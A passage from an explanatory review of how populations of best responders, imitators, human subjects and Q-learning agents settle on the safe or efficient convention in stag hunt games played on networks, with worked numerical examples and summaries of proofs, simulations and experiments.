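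These results describe the share of time a population spends in each convention over the long run, so change can still be slow on highly connected networks. Adding random links to a ring can make all-hare more dominant eventually, while also delaying its arrival in a population that starts at stag. A designer who adds links to improve coordination on a difficult task could therefore strengthen the safe convention, unless the agents start at stag and the run ends before they leave it.

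### Mistakes that depend on the convention

Logit players err less at hare than at stag. We can just as easily imagine players erring less at stag, because they experiment more when they are dissatisfied than when they are content. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that if mistake rates may differ between states, suitable small rates can support any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes.

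In the running example with 100 well-mixed players, it takes 25 mistakes to leave stag and 76 to leave hare. If players err with probability ε at all-hare but only ε² at all-stag, the 25 mistakes are as rare as 50 ordinary ones. Stag is still easier to leave, so hare remains stochastically stable. With ε³, the 25 mistakes count as 75, and hare remains stochastically stable by a margin of one mistake. With ε⁴, they count as 100, and stag becomes stochastically stable.

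The prediction is easier to overturn when the payoffs are closer. In Weidenholzer's example, 101 players need 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant convention and 60 to leave it, so ε² is enough to reverse the result.

The more plausible pattern depends on where mistakes come from. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations*, a 2005 article, discusses a model by Van Damme and Weibull in which avoiding mistakes takes effort, and players weigh that effort against the payoffs they would lose. They make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which the article attributes to their attention to payoff losses, not to the effort of avoiding mistakes. Agents that explore more when their rewards are low might instead give stag the advantage.

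Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi defended the prediction for local interaction in *Contagion and state dependent mutations*. As Weidenholzer explains their argument, the number of mistakes needed to bring in the risk-dominant convention on a ring stays the same as the population grows, while the number needed to dislodge it rises. In a large enough population, moderate differences in mistake rates therefore cannot reverse the result. On the ring of 100 players, one mistake can bring in hare, and removing it takes 50. Even if players at all-stag erred with probability ε⁴, that one mistake would count as only 4.

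Under this defence, the long-run prediction still holds, but convergence is much slower. If ε is 1%, ε⁴ is one in 100 million, and the wait for the first lasting pair of hare players rises from about a period and a half to about 1.5 million periods.

### Longer memories

Ellison's players react only to the last period. In Young's 1993 model, each player best-responds to r observations sampled from the last m rounds. This model also favours the risk-dominant convention in the long run.

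In the running example, a player who sees ten past choices switches from stag to hare if three of them are hare, but needs to see eight stag choices to switch back. With a sample of 30, those thresholds rise to eight hare choices and 23 stag choices. This suggests that with a larger sample, hare keeps its advantage, but more mistakes have to appear in the sample before anyone switches. If the record is longer but the sample stays the same size, mistakes remain visible for longer, so they don't have to happen close together, but any one sample is less likely to include them.

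Memory also slows the spread of hare on a ring. Suppose each player has two neighbours and best-responds to everything they did in the last ten periods. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave their language-model agents a record of at most ten interactions. A stag player next to a run of hare players has 20 observations and switches once six of them are hare, which takes six periods because only one of its neighbours plays hare. The run therefore takes about 300 periods to cover a ring of 100 players, compared with 49 when players remember one period.

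Starting such a run is much harder still, because some player has to see six hare choices among its 20 observations, and one or two mistakes are no longer enough. If everyone errs one time in a hundred, the chance that a given player sees this many at a given moment is about 3 in 100 million. The number of mistakes needed still doesn't depend on the size of the ring, whereas 100 well-mixed players with the same memory would need about 250 mistakes within ten periods.

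With unlimited memory, hare almost stops spreading. Suppose players give equal weight to everything their neighbours have ever done, and that hare first appears next to a stag player after 100 periods in which everyone played stag. That player switches once hare makes up more than a quarter of their observations, which takes another 100 periods. The next player has by then seen 200 periods of stag and switches at around period 400, and the one after that at around period 800. Each step doubles the time, so the tenth player switches only after about 100,000 periods. Unless new runs of hare start elsewhere, a ring of 100 that begins at stag would stay mostly at stag in any feasible experiment, even though every player at the border would earn more from hare.

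## Proofs and simulations in which the efficient convention wins

Best responders at a border with hare players give up stag because half their neighbours play hare. Imitators instead copy whoever earned most. In a stag hunt, the highest payoff goes to a stag player whose partners all hunt stag too, so imitators who can see such a player copy it, even if their own partners play hare.

Imitation alone does not lead to stag, however. Mailath and colleagues' players were close to imitators, but they ended up at hare because everyone played everyone. Two stag players among 100 earn 4 each while every hare player earns 297, and stag keeps earning less than hare until at least 76 players have adopted it. For imitation to favour stag, some stag players must meet mostly each other, and other players must see how well they do.

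### One random partner per period

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, kept the copying but gave each player a single random partner per period. They proved that the efficient convention is then selected as mistakes become rare, and that the population reaches it relatively fast.

Weidenholzer explains the proof with a simplified rule, under which everyone copies the single highest earner. Suppose 100 players all play hare and each errs one time in a hundred. With 50 pairs per period, two players who both hunt stag by mistake will meet about once in 200 periods. Both then earn 4, nobody else earns more than 3, and everyone who revises switches to stag. To reverse the switch, mistakes must put at least one hare player in every pair, since a single pair of stag players would still earn the most. That happens about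 once in 10⁸⁵ periods.

In Robson and Vega-Redondo's own model, players compare the average payoffs of the two actions, which makes stag easier to displace. Two stag players who meet can still convert everyone to stag, but 21 players who choose hare by mistake can now convert everyone back if all 21 meet stag players.

Miękisz found in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that the result depends on population size and on who revises when. In a very small population, one hare player can pull the stag players' average payoff below the hare payoff of 3, and hare remains stochastically stable. With the running example's payoffs, this happens only with fewer than five players, but if a hare is worth 3.9, it happens with up to 40.

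Miękisz proved that if players revise one at a time, then at any low but fixed mistake rate, a large enough population plays mostly hare. When two stag players happen to meet, only one other player switches to stag before the pairs are redrawn. The three stag players then probably all meet hare players and earn nothing, so the next player to revise chooses hare. If everyone revises together, a large population keeps playing mostly stag. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result therefore relies on many players reacting to the same lucky meeting.

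### Copying on a ring

On a ring, stag players can keep meeting each other without relying on chance. *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2006) replaces Ellison's best responders with imitators. In this model, whether stag wins depends on how many neighbours each player has.

Suppose everyone plays three neighbours on each side and sees what those six earned. A hare player always earns 18. Where a long run of stag players meets a long run of hare players, the stag player at the border earns 12, the next one in earns 16, the third earns 20 and those further in earn 24. The hare player at the border sees the stag player earning 20, so it switches to stag. A best responder in its place would keep playing hare, because it has only three stag neighbours and would earn 12 from stag.

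The imitator's payoff drops from 18 to 12 when it switches to stag, but it doesn't switch back because it can now see a stag player earning 24. Copying removes the fear of being let down only because the player ignores the loss, which ends once the run of stag players has grown past it.

With one neighbour on each side, a hare player at the border earns 6 and the only stag player it sees earns 4, so it doesn't switch. The stag player at the border sees another stag player earning 8 and doesn't switch either, so the border stays where it is until someone makes a mistake. A lone hare player among stag players also keeps playing hare, because it earns 6 and its two neighbours earn 4. Hare can therefore take over through a series of single mistakes, while stag needs three adjacent mistakes in one period to survive. Weidenholzer reports that hare is the only stochastically stable convention on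 this ring.

In the running example, having two neighbours on each side produces an exact tie. With three or more on each side, stag wins if the ring is large enough. A ring of N players with k neighbours on each side is large enough if N is greater than 4k², so 100 players with k = 3 easily qualify. In that ring, six mistakes are enough to establish stag, but at least 17 are needed to dislodge it.

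But those six mistakes must happen close together on the network and in the same period. If agents make one mistake per hundred choices, the wait is about two billion periods. A population that starts at hare would therefore stay there in any experiment, even though the theory predicts stag in the long run.

### Seeing beyond one's own partners

Stag spreads more easily if players can see further than they play. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, studied imitators who play only their immediate neighbours but also observe some players beyond them. On a ring where everyone plays one neighbour on each side, it is enough to see two players on each side. Three adjacent stag players then spread stag like this:

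| Period | Nine neighbouring players (S = stag, H = hare) |
|---|---|
| 0 | H H H S S S H H H |
| 1 | H H S S S S S H H |
| 2 | H S S S S S S S H |

In period 0 the middle stag player earns 8, the two beside it earn 4 and every hare player earns 6. The hare players next to this group of three can see the middle player, so they copy it. The group grows by two players each period and covers a ring of 100 in 49 periods, as fast as hare spreads among Ellison's best responders. The wait for the three initial mistakes is about 10,000 periods, compared with about 100 for two adjacent hare mistakes in Ellison's model.

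Players therefore need to see the action and payoff of at least some of their partners' partners. They don't need to know the game's payoffs or predict anyone's choice. They also need a fair way to compare earnings, which is easy on a ring because everyone has the same number of partners. On a network with hubs, a hare player with 50 partners would earn 150 in total and a stag player with four stag partners only 16, so imitators who compared totals would copy the hare player.

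The 2008 result holds on any network where interactions are not "too global". Weidenholzer states this condition as requiring more non-overlapping neighbourhoods in the network than there are players in its smallest neighbourhood. Stag can then spread from one small group. Morris proved that this is impossible among best responders when stag is a best response only if more than half of a player's neighbours play it. The shape of the group still matters, and Boyer and Jonard (2010), in *Imitation and Efficient Contagion*, identified the cohesion of the efficient cluster as the key element in coordination games.

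An earlier, often-cited result by Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked (1998) concerns a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010) describe it in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*: players on a circle imitate each other, which can help them cooperate. Cooperators who are grouped together do well enough to be copied, much like a run of stag players. But cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round of that game, so the result isn't about choosing between two conventions.

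The 2010 paper examines games in which a group does only as well as its least diligent member. Suppose effort can be 1 or 2, and each player receives the lowest effort in its neighbourhood minus half its own effort. If everyone chooses 2, each earns 1. If one player drops to 1, it earns 0.5 while its partners earn nothing. That player sees nobody earning more, so it never returns to 2. If players see only their partners, the lowest effort wins on every network. High effort can survive if players see further and the network meets a condition like the one above.

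Imitators don't reliably find the best convention even when it is also the safest. *Imitation, local interaction, and efficiency* (Chen, Chow and Wu, 2012) studies players on a ring in a game where one equilibrium is both efficient and risk-dominant. When players interacted only with their immediate neighbours, the other equilibrium could still emerge in the long run, as could some mixtures of the two.

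### Moving away from hare players

Best responders can also settle on stag if they can choose their partners, because a stag player can then leave a hare neighbour instead of switching to hare.

Jeffrey Ely modelled this with two locations. Players meet only those at their own location, care about their average payoff, and choose both where to live and what to play. Suppose 100 players all live in one place and play hare, and one of them moves by mistake to the empty location and plays stag. Anyone who joins that player and plays stag earns 4 instead of 3, so everyone follows. One mistake is therefore enough to bring in the efficient convention, while ending it takes about 25 mistakes.

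Jörg Oechssler showed that having many small locations helps the efficient convention win even when players make no mistakes. If 100 players in one place choose at random, the chance that three quarters of them start by playing stag is less than one in a million. If they instead form 25 groups of four, each group has a one in 16 chance of starting with all four playing stag. There is then an 80% chance that at least one group starts this way, and everyone else can move there.

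These results assume that the better location has room for everyone. Anwar limited how many players each location can hold. In the running example, with 100 players and two locations, the critical capacity is 75. If each location holds 80, then in the long run one location is full and plays stag, while the other 20 players play hare. This is because it takes 20 mistakes to switch the stag location to hare, but only 15 to switch the 20 hare players to stag. If each location holds only 60, it takes 15 mistakes to switch a full stag location to hare and 30 to switch the other 40 players to stag, so both locations end up playing hare.

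### Paying for links

Players may also choose partners one by one. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, as Weidenholzer presents it, a player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the links it forms, minus c for each link. A hare player earns 3 − c from any partner, so it links to everyone if c is below 3. A stag player earns 4 − c from another stag player but loses c by linking to a hare player, so it links only to stag players. Stag earns more than hare when the share of other players choosing stag is above (3 − c)/(4 − c).

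| Cost of each link | Share of others who must play stag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 1/3 |

If links cost less than 2, hare is stochastically stable, and if they cost more, stag is. Hare is attractive because it earns something from every partner, and a high link cost uses up most of that income.

This result depends on how links form. In Jackson and Watts's model, both players pay for a link, and they choose links and actions separately. When link costs are low, players again settle on hare, but when costs are high, both conventions are stochastically stable.

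Players reach stag in Ely's model, where they move freely, but hare in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's, where they choose their links. Weidenholzer attributes the difference to whether players care about their average or total payoff, since one stag partner gives a higher average than 50 hare partners but a lower total. Weidenholzer and Mathias Staudigl found that limiting the number of links weakens hare's advantage in total payoff. If links are free but each player can keep only four, a hare player earns at most 12. Once five players anywhere hunt stag, anyone can earn 16 by linking to four of them and hunting stag too, however large the population is.

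### A million simulated rings

The proofs cover only special cases, and most describe what happens as the mistake rate approaches zero. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, simulated the cases in between. They ran 1,118,149 populations, each with 20 to 60 players on a ring, for at least 200,000 periods. For each run, they randomly drew how far players interacted, how far they could see, how often neighbours actually played each other, and a mistake rate between 1% and 10%. Players imitated whoever had the highest average payoff per interaction among those they could see.

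Hare is the safe choice in this game, but it is less efficient than stag. Two stag players earn 1 each, and two hare players earn 0.7 each. When a hare player meets a stag player, the hare player earns 0.5 and the stag player earns nothing. But hare's advantage is smaller than in the running example, since stag is the better reply once 58% of partners play it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted only the time when everyone was playing the same action. Averaged across all runs, the population played stag for about 56% of that time.

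| Condition | Time at stag if it held | Time at stag if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Players saw further than they played | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| The ring had more than (2k + 1)² players | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Both | 99.2% | 51.1% |

Their main finding is that stag becomes less common with more interaction, whether players have more neighbours or play the same neighbours more often. This seems to conflict with the 2006 result, in which stag needs a minimum number of neighbours, but that proof also requires a ring of more than 4k² players, where k is the number of neighbours on each side. A ring of 60 meets this condition only if k is at most three. Most of the simulated players had many more neighbours, which made their populations close to well-mixed. In over 100,000 further runs, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2020), in *Imitation, network size, and efficiency*, found that stag often prevails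 on rings that fail the condition, and becomes gradually less common the further a ring is from meeting it.

Adding players stopped helping once a ring was large relative to its neighbourhoods. Letting players see beyond their partners helped, but letting them see further still helped much less. The tie-breaking rule and whether everyone revised at once made almost no difference, unlike in Miękisz's large populations.

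The starting point still mattered after 200,000 periods. Populations that began with mostly stag players spent 74% of their uniform time at stag, compared with 37% for those that began with mostly hare players. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reran every population without mistakes, 55% went to stag, almost the same as the average with mistakes. The effects of neighbourhood size and visibility remained after they controlled for where each population would have gone without mistakes, but most of the benefit of a larger ring disappeared. A larger ring therefore probably helps by making more random starting points lead to stag.

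### Best responders who don't reach hare

Simulations of best responders can also end at stag when theory favours hare. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2010) simulated stag hunts among about 1,000 players with six neighbours on average. It used random networks, networks with hubs, a real network of scientific co-authors, and artificial social networks with similar communities. Players revised their choices one at a time, about 5,000 times each before measurement began, with an error rate of either zero or 2%. On every kind of network, the risk-dominant convention sometimes failed to take over.

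This is partly because runs without mistakes cannot leave a stable state. On the social networks, many of these runs ended with some communities playing stag and others playing hare, because each community had too few outside links for its neighbours to convert it. With a 2% mistake rate, most runs that began with equal numbers of each action ended in a single convention.

But the starting point still mattered when players made mistakes. On the networks with hubs, populations that began with only 5% stag players reached stag only where the payoffs strongly favoured it, and the same was true of hare in populations that began with 5% hare players. Tomassini and Pestelacci point to finite populations and limited running time as reasons. Hare also spreads less easily on random networks than on a ring, and Montanari and Saberi's exponential waiting times on random networks suggest that 5,000 revisions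 per player could be far too few.

These runs therefore provide little evidence about which convention is stochastically stable, but they show that best responders can stay at either convention for a long time, including an inefficient one that is not even risk-dominant. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, found similar behaviour on random networks where players differ in how many neighbours they need before joining in. Even where full coordination on the efficient action is stochastically stable, best responders can get stuck in one of a vast number of inefficient equilibria, and so can reinforcement learners with long memories.

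### Copying the best agent in training

Some AI training methods resemble imitation. In population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, many agents train in parallel, and the training program periodically replaces weak agents with slightly altered copies of strong ones. Evolutionary methods also keep and modify the highest-scoring agents. The program has access to every agent's score, so information reaches well beyond each agent's partners.

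Whether such copying favours stag depends on how the agents earn their scores. Suppose two of 100 agents hunt stag, and each agent plays thousands of games against random partners before any copying. The stag agents average about 0.04 per game and the hare agents 3, so the program copies hare. Miękisz notes that as the number of matches per period grows, Robson and Vega-Redondo's model approaches the well-mixed one, where hare wins. Averaging over many games is good practice for measuring an agent's skill, but here it removes the lucky pairings that stag needs to spread. If the program instead keeps agents in fixed teams and copies the best team, two stag agents playing together average 4, so the program copies stag.

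The likeness is also weaker because the program copies an agent's whole neural network, not just its choice between stag and hare. In a richer task, the best scorer might succeed because of an unrelated skill, and its convention would spread along with that skill. Agents that learn only from their own rewards, as ordinary Q-learning and policy-gradient agents do, don't imitate. A hare-playing Q-learner next to a successful group of stag players can't observe what they earn unless its designer includes that information in its observations.

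## Experiments with people on circles and lattices

People can plan ahead, unlike the best responders and imitators in these models. In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000) tested theories like Ellison's on 432 students at the University of Karlsruhe.

In their game, two stag players earned 90 points each and two hare players earned 80. When a stag player met a hare player, the hare player earned 60 and the stag player 10. R + S is therefore 100 and T + P is 140, so hare is risk-dominant, and the threshold share is 70%. A person with two neighbours should hunt stag only if both of them do, and a person with four only if at least three do. Efficiency added little to earnings, since a student could earn 18 German marks in a session of all stag and 16 in a session of all hare.

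Each group played 20 rounds and knew this from the start. After every round, players learned how many of their neighbours had chosen each action. Those on a circle or lattice knew that their neighbours had other neighbours, but not the shape or size of the network. In closed groups of three, everyone played both of the others. A player's score was either the average or the lowest of the payoffs from all partners. Eight separate groups played each version.

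| Network | People | Score | Stag in round 1 | Stag over 20 rounds | Groups that reached all-stag | Groups that reached all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group, two partners | 3 | Average | 75% | 88% | 8 | 1 |
| Circle, two neighbours | 8 | Average | 69% | 72% | 5 | 2 |
| Circle, four neighbours | 16 | Average | 53% | 66% | 4 | 1 |
| Lattice, four neighbours | 16 | Average | 49% | 39% | 1 | 5 |
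| Closed group, two partners | 3 | Lowest | 71% | 85% | 7 | 2 |
| Circle, two neighbours | 8 | Lowest | 53% | 25% | 1 | 8 |

Some groups reached both conventions at different times, and some reached neither.

Berninghaus and colleagues conclude that people on a circle coordinate on stag less than people in closed groups. The evidence comes mainly from the lowest-payoff game, where the rates were 25% on circles and 85% in closed groups. With averaged payoffs, which are closer to Ellison's model, the rates were 72% and 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The circles also had eight members and the closed groups three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network.

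With averaged payoffs, the circles reached stag much more often than Ellison's players would have. If everyone has two neighbours and best-responds, a whole circle can play stag in one round only if it did so in the round before. When 69% of people start with stag, the chance that all eight members of a circle do so is about 5%. Yet five of the eight circles reached stag, and four of them stayed there.

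Having four neighbours instead of two made no significant difference over the whole session. But the four-neighbour circles started with clearly fewer stag players and then nearly caught up, so a larger neighbourhood may have discouraged people from playing stag at first and encouraged it later. These circles also had twice as many people, so it is hard to tell whether neighbourhood size caused this pattern.

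### What people did at the border

Best responders at a border, with one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour, would always choose hare under either way of scoring. The choices that Berninghaus and colleagues recorded on circles with two neighbours look quite different:

| Score | Stag players at a border who switched to hare | Hare players at a border who switched to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20% | 18% |
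| Lowest | 35% | 13% |

With averaged payoffs, the border moved almost as often towards hare as towards stag. At these rates, it would move less than half a place into the stag run over 20 rounds, compared with about four places in the lowest-payoff game and 20 among best responders. The two games probably differ because a stag player at the border gives up 20 points a round by sticking with stag when payoffs are averaged, and 50 when only the lowest counts.

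People also tended to repeat their previous choice. On the circles with averaged payoffs, even stag players whose neighbours had both just played hare chose stag again more than half the time. Berninghaus and colleagues call this lock-in and suggest it reflects either inertia or lasting differences between people.

This stubbornness may fade over time. When one neighbour had played stag and the other hare, people on these circles chose hare 40% of the time in the first ten rounds and 60% in the last ten, so longer sessions might favour hare. But Berninghaus and Ehrhart found in 1998 that groups with more rounds to play were more likely to coordinate on stag, perhaps because people are more willing to accept early losses when they have more rounds to make them up.

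### Why the lattice did worse than the circle

The most surprising result is that people played hare much more on the lattice than on the circle, because contagion theory suggests the opposite order. The difference was significant, and both groups had received the same instructions. In this game, hare is the better reply once more than 30% of a player's neighbours choose it. By Morris's thresholds, a small group of hare players could therefore convert a long line where each player has four neighbours, but not a large lattice. No lattice settled into a stable mixture of the two actions, although the game allows mixtures with eight or twelve stag players.

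Berninghaus and colleagues think the lattice made neighbours look less predictable. People changed their action in 14.1% of rounds on the lattice and 10.9% on the circle, and those who had seen more changes around them were more likely to choose hare. To check whether the network alone could cause the extra changes, the researchers simulated players who followed the same fixed rule on both networks, choosing hare with a probability that depended only on their neighbours' last choices. These players changed action 50% of the time on the lattice and 27% on the circle.

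The reason is that a 4 × 4 lattice with its edges joined can be coloured like a chessboard, so that players on white squares have only black neighbours and players on black squares have only white ones. If players react only to their neighbours, the white players' choices in one round depend on the black players' choices in the round before, which depend on the white players' choices in the round before that. A player's choices in successive rounds therefore belong to separate chains of events and match only by chance. On the circle, a player's neighbours are also linked to each other, which connects the two chains. People changed their choices less than the simulated players did because they also tended to repeat their own last choice.

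Berninghaus and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that the difference itself could be due to chance. The explanation is easy to test on AI agents, though. An experimenter can give language-model agents the same prompt on both networks and let them act one at a time, which breaks up the chessboard pattern.

### Networks that look more like real ones

In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, Cassar (2007) found that people mostly chose the efficient action on all three kinds of network, and did so significantly more often on small-world networks. Clustering and path length both significantly affected individual choices.

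Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, describe Cassar's experiment as having 18 people, with four neighbours each on average, play about 80 rounds. They doubt that the small-world advantage is real, because the differences were small and Cassar observed only ten runs in all.

Antonioni and colleagues used an equivalent game in their own experiment. Two stag players earn 5 each, two hare players earn 3 each, and when the two types meet, the hare player earns 4 and the stag player 1. R + S (6) is less than T + P (7), so hare is again risk-dominant, with a threshold share of two thirds. The experiment placed 20 people in either a random network or one made of tightly linked groups of five. Each person had five neighbours in both types of network. Each group of 20 played on four networks in succession, for 30 rounds each.

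At least 80% of people chose stag in the first round, and most networks soon approached full coordination on it. The share of people choosing stag did not detectably differ between the two kinds of network. In the last round on the tightly linked networks, all members chose stag in three quarters of the groups of five. When Antonioni and colleagues simulated players who best-respond but err one time in ten, hare took over on both networks, even if 80% of players began with stag.

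Imitation of successful neighbours cannot explain this, because people never saw their neighbours' earnings. People's tendency to repeat their own choices explains more of it. Someone who had just chosen stag was 50 to 57 percentage points more likely to choose stag next than someone who had just chosen hare, after controlling for their neighbours' previous choices.

The threshold shares in this game and in the Karlsruhe game are almost the same, but people in the Karlsruhe circles chose stag far less often at the start. This may be because moving from all-hare to all-stag raised earnings by two thirds here and by only an eighth in Karlsruhe. People may respond to that gain even though Ellison's players ignore it.

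Frey, Corten and Buskens also found no effect of the network in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*. Experienced players coordinated on the efficient convention even though it was risk-dominated. Inexperienced groups took longer to adapt to each other, but the network's shape did not affect how likely they were to reach the efficient convention. These networks had only six people, and Antonioni and colleagues note that in most runs everyone could see everyone else's choices, so conventions had little chance to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

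In *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, Zhang and Bolton (2012) found a large network effect. When half the people had three neighbours and the rest had two, over 90% chose the efficient action in every round. When only a quarter had three neighbours, roughly 50% to 70% did. But the payoffs also changed with the number of neighbours, because each neighbour who also chose the efficient action was worth 80 points, while choosing it cost 100 or 130 points however many neighbours a person had.

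We can test for risk dominance by dividing that cost among the neighbours. At a cost of 100, a person with two neighbours faces R = 30 and S = −50 against a safe payoff of zero, so the safe action is risk-dominant. A person with three neighbours faces about 47 and −33, so the efficient action is risk-dominant. Giving people more neighbours therefore made the efficient action less risky. Zhang and Bolton also reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round, so there was no lasting border across which a convention could spread.

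### Where 20 rounds can lead

First choices matter a lot in sessions this short. Antonioni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by My and others, who compared circles of eight people with well-mixed groups in three stag hunts. Most people began with stag, which strongly influenced the result. Circles ended at hare more often than well-mixed groups did, especially when the payoffs made stag harder to sustain, but circles still often ended at stag.

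Rare mistakes have little time to affect play in these experiments. On the Karlsruhe circle with two neighbours and averaged payoffs, stag players with two stag neighbours switched to hare about one time in a hundred. At that rate, a circle of eight that reaches stag in round five will make only one or two more mistakes before round 20. These sessions show where groups go from their first choices, but they provide little evidence of where mistakes would eventually take them. AI agents can play the same games for thousands of rounds, which makes the long-run effect of mistakes much easier to study.

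### What people's mistakes look like

In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) ran longer sessions of 150 rounds to see whether a few deviations can move a whole group. They placed 20 people on a circle with four neighbours each. Everyone chose red or blue and earned one unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Half also earned a bonus for choosing red, and the other half for choosing blue.

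All-red and all-blue are equally efficient and equally risky by design, so comparing R + S with T + P favours neither. But the game does test the part of Ellison's argument in which mistakes set off a change that then spreads by itself. With a bonus of one unit, everyone choosing their favourite colour is stable if players best-respond, but two well-placed deviations can start a cascade that brings the whole circle to one colour. All three groups with this bonus soon settled on a single colour and stayed there. With a bonus of three units, such cascades die out, and all three groups remained mixed.

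Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, analysed the individual choices from these experiments. They found that 96% of choices were myopic best responses, and that people deviated less often when deviating cost more. Deviations also depended on recent payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error, and some people deviated more than others. They found little evidence that deviations clustered over time or among neighbours.

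The logit rule fits this pattern reasonably well. Mäs and Helbing estimated β at 1.5, which implies that people choose the worse colour about 18% of the time when its payoff is one unit lower and 1% when it is three units lower. But the figure of 96% is less impressive than it looks, because they withheld neighbours' payoffs and the shape of the network so that people would have little to go on except their neighbours' last choices. Also, once a group has settled on a colour, almost any sensible rule leads to the same choice as best response.

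People also deliberately deviated from best response when it was obviously failing. Mäs and Helbing rewired the circle so that people were linked only to those with the opposite favourite colour. With the smaller bonus, best responders would all switch colours every round without ever matching, and random mistakes at the estimated rate would not end this cycle within 150 rounds. The three groups of people who faced this problem quickly settled on one colour.

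Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reached a different conclusion about how payoffs affect deviations. They had 20 people play for 200 rounds in a well-mixed population. Two subgroups again preferred different conventions, so this game also does not set safety against efficiency. More than 92% of choices were best responses. Deviations depended on the payoff of the best response but not on the payoff of the deviation, and they became rarer over time. Some people said afterwards that they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the current state.

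This disagreement matters for the stag hunt. People's mistakes favour hare, as logit mistakes do, if they depend on the loss, but could favour stag if they depend on the best response's payoff.

The Karlsruhe data are inconclusive. On both circles with averaged payoffs, people whose neighbours had all made the same choice as them left hare about 2% of the time and stag about 1%, although leaving hare cost more than twice as much. On the lattice, they left hare 0.4% of the time and stag 1.5%. These departures were rare and there were few groups, so either pattern could be due to chance.

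How often people make mistakes in a given stag hunt may depend on which other games they have recently seen. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) studied coordination without a network and attributed nearly half the variability in behaviour to imprecision in how people process the game. People coordinated more often when the payoffs they faced came from a narrower range.

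## Q-learning agents in equations and network simulations

The people in most of these experiments knew the payoffs and saw what their neighbours had chosen. A Q-learning agent needs neither. It observes only its own reward, and after each game it adjusts its estimate of the action it has just taken:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)].

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the way that the old estimate moves toward the new reward. The full rule also adds a discounted estimate of future rewards. For an agent that keeps no record of past rounds, this eventually adds the same amount to the estimates for both actions, so it doesn't affect which one the agent prefers.

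Under "ε-greedy" exploration, the agent picks at random with probability ε, so it takes its less favoured action with probability ε/2. These mistakes are independent and equally likely no matter how much payoff they lose, as Ellison assumed. The agent differs from Ellison's players in the information it has and the length of its memory.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, describe an agent's estimate for each action as a discounted history of the rewards from that action. At a learning rate of 0.1, the last seven tries of an action carry about half the weight. An agent with an exploration rate of 10% takes its less favoured action only once in 20 periods, so seven tries of that action take about 140 periods.

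Suppose such an agent sits on a ring with two neighbours and has long played stag among stag players. Its estimates are 8 for stag and 6 for hare. If one neighbour switches to hare permanently, stag pays 4. A best responder would switch in the next period. The Q-learner's estimate of stag falls towards 4 and drops below 6 after seven periods, so it switches then. Hare would still spread around the ring, but about seven times more slowly.

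Going back from hare to stag is much harder. Suppose a Q-learner has long played hare and values stag at 0 when both its neighbours switch to stag. It needs 14 tries of stag, each yielding 8, before its estimate of stag passes the 6 it gets from hare. At one try in 20 periods, that takes about 280 periods, and the neighbours would probably have given up on stag by then. An old estimate of hare, by contrast, is still correct, because hare yields 3 per partner whatever the partner does.

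### The gap between two estimates

These examples suggest that learning from rewards favours hare. But in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived a selection rule for Q-learners that can favour stag even when hare is risk-dominant.

Their learner plays against a copy of itself that always has the same estimates, so the action with the highest estimate changes for both at the same moment. After each batch of B games, the learner averages the rewards it got from each action and updates each estimate once. Its exploration rate never falls.

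What matters is how far the favourite action's estimate is ahead. Suppose that action is stag. The copy then plays stag with probability 1 − ε/2. Against a stag player, stag pays R − T more than hare, and against a hare player it pays P − S less. Stag's lead therefore settles around

G(stag) = (1 − ε/2)(R − T) − (ε/2)(P − S).

If hare is the favourite, its lead settles around

G(hare) = (1 − ε/2)(P − S) − (ε/2)(R − T).

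In the running example, these leads are 1 − 2ε and 3 − 2ε. Both are positive when ε is below one half, so the learner can stay at either convention.

Luck keeps pushing the lead away from its resting point. The copy sometimes departs from its favourite action, which makes rewards vary, and an average over few games varies more than an average over many. When stag is the favourite, the estimate of stag rests on nearly the whole batch. When hare is the favourite, it rests on only Bε/2 games, and a couple of lucky meetings can raise it considerably. After each batch, the lead's random movement has a variance of about α²/B times one of these quantities:

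σ²(stag) = (ε/2)(R − S)² + (1 − ε/2)(T − P)²

σ²(hare) = (1 − ε/2)(R − S)² + (ε/2)(T − P)²

The terms with R − S come from the estimate of stag's value, and the terms with T − P come from the estimate of hare's value. Larger batches reduce the noise at both conventions.

The learner switches when luck pushes the lead all the way to zero. One misleading batch is rarely enough, because the next one pulls the lead back towards its resting point. Geng and colleagues model this as a random walk with a constant pull towards one value, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and obtain an expected wait that grows like

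exp[(B/α) × G²/σ²].

We can treat G²/σ² as a score for each convention. The convention with the higher score takes longer to leave, and as the noise shrinks, the learner spends nearly all its time there. Stag is therefore the selected convention when

G²(stag)/σ²(stag) > G²(hare)/σ²(hare).

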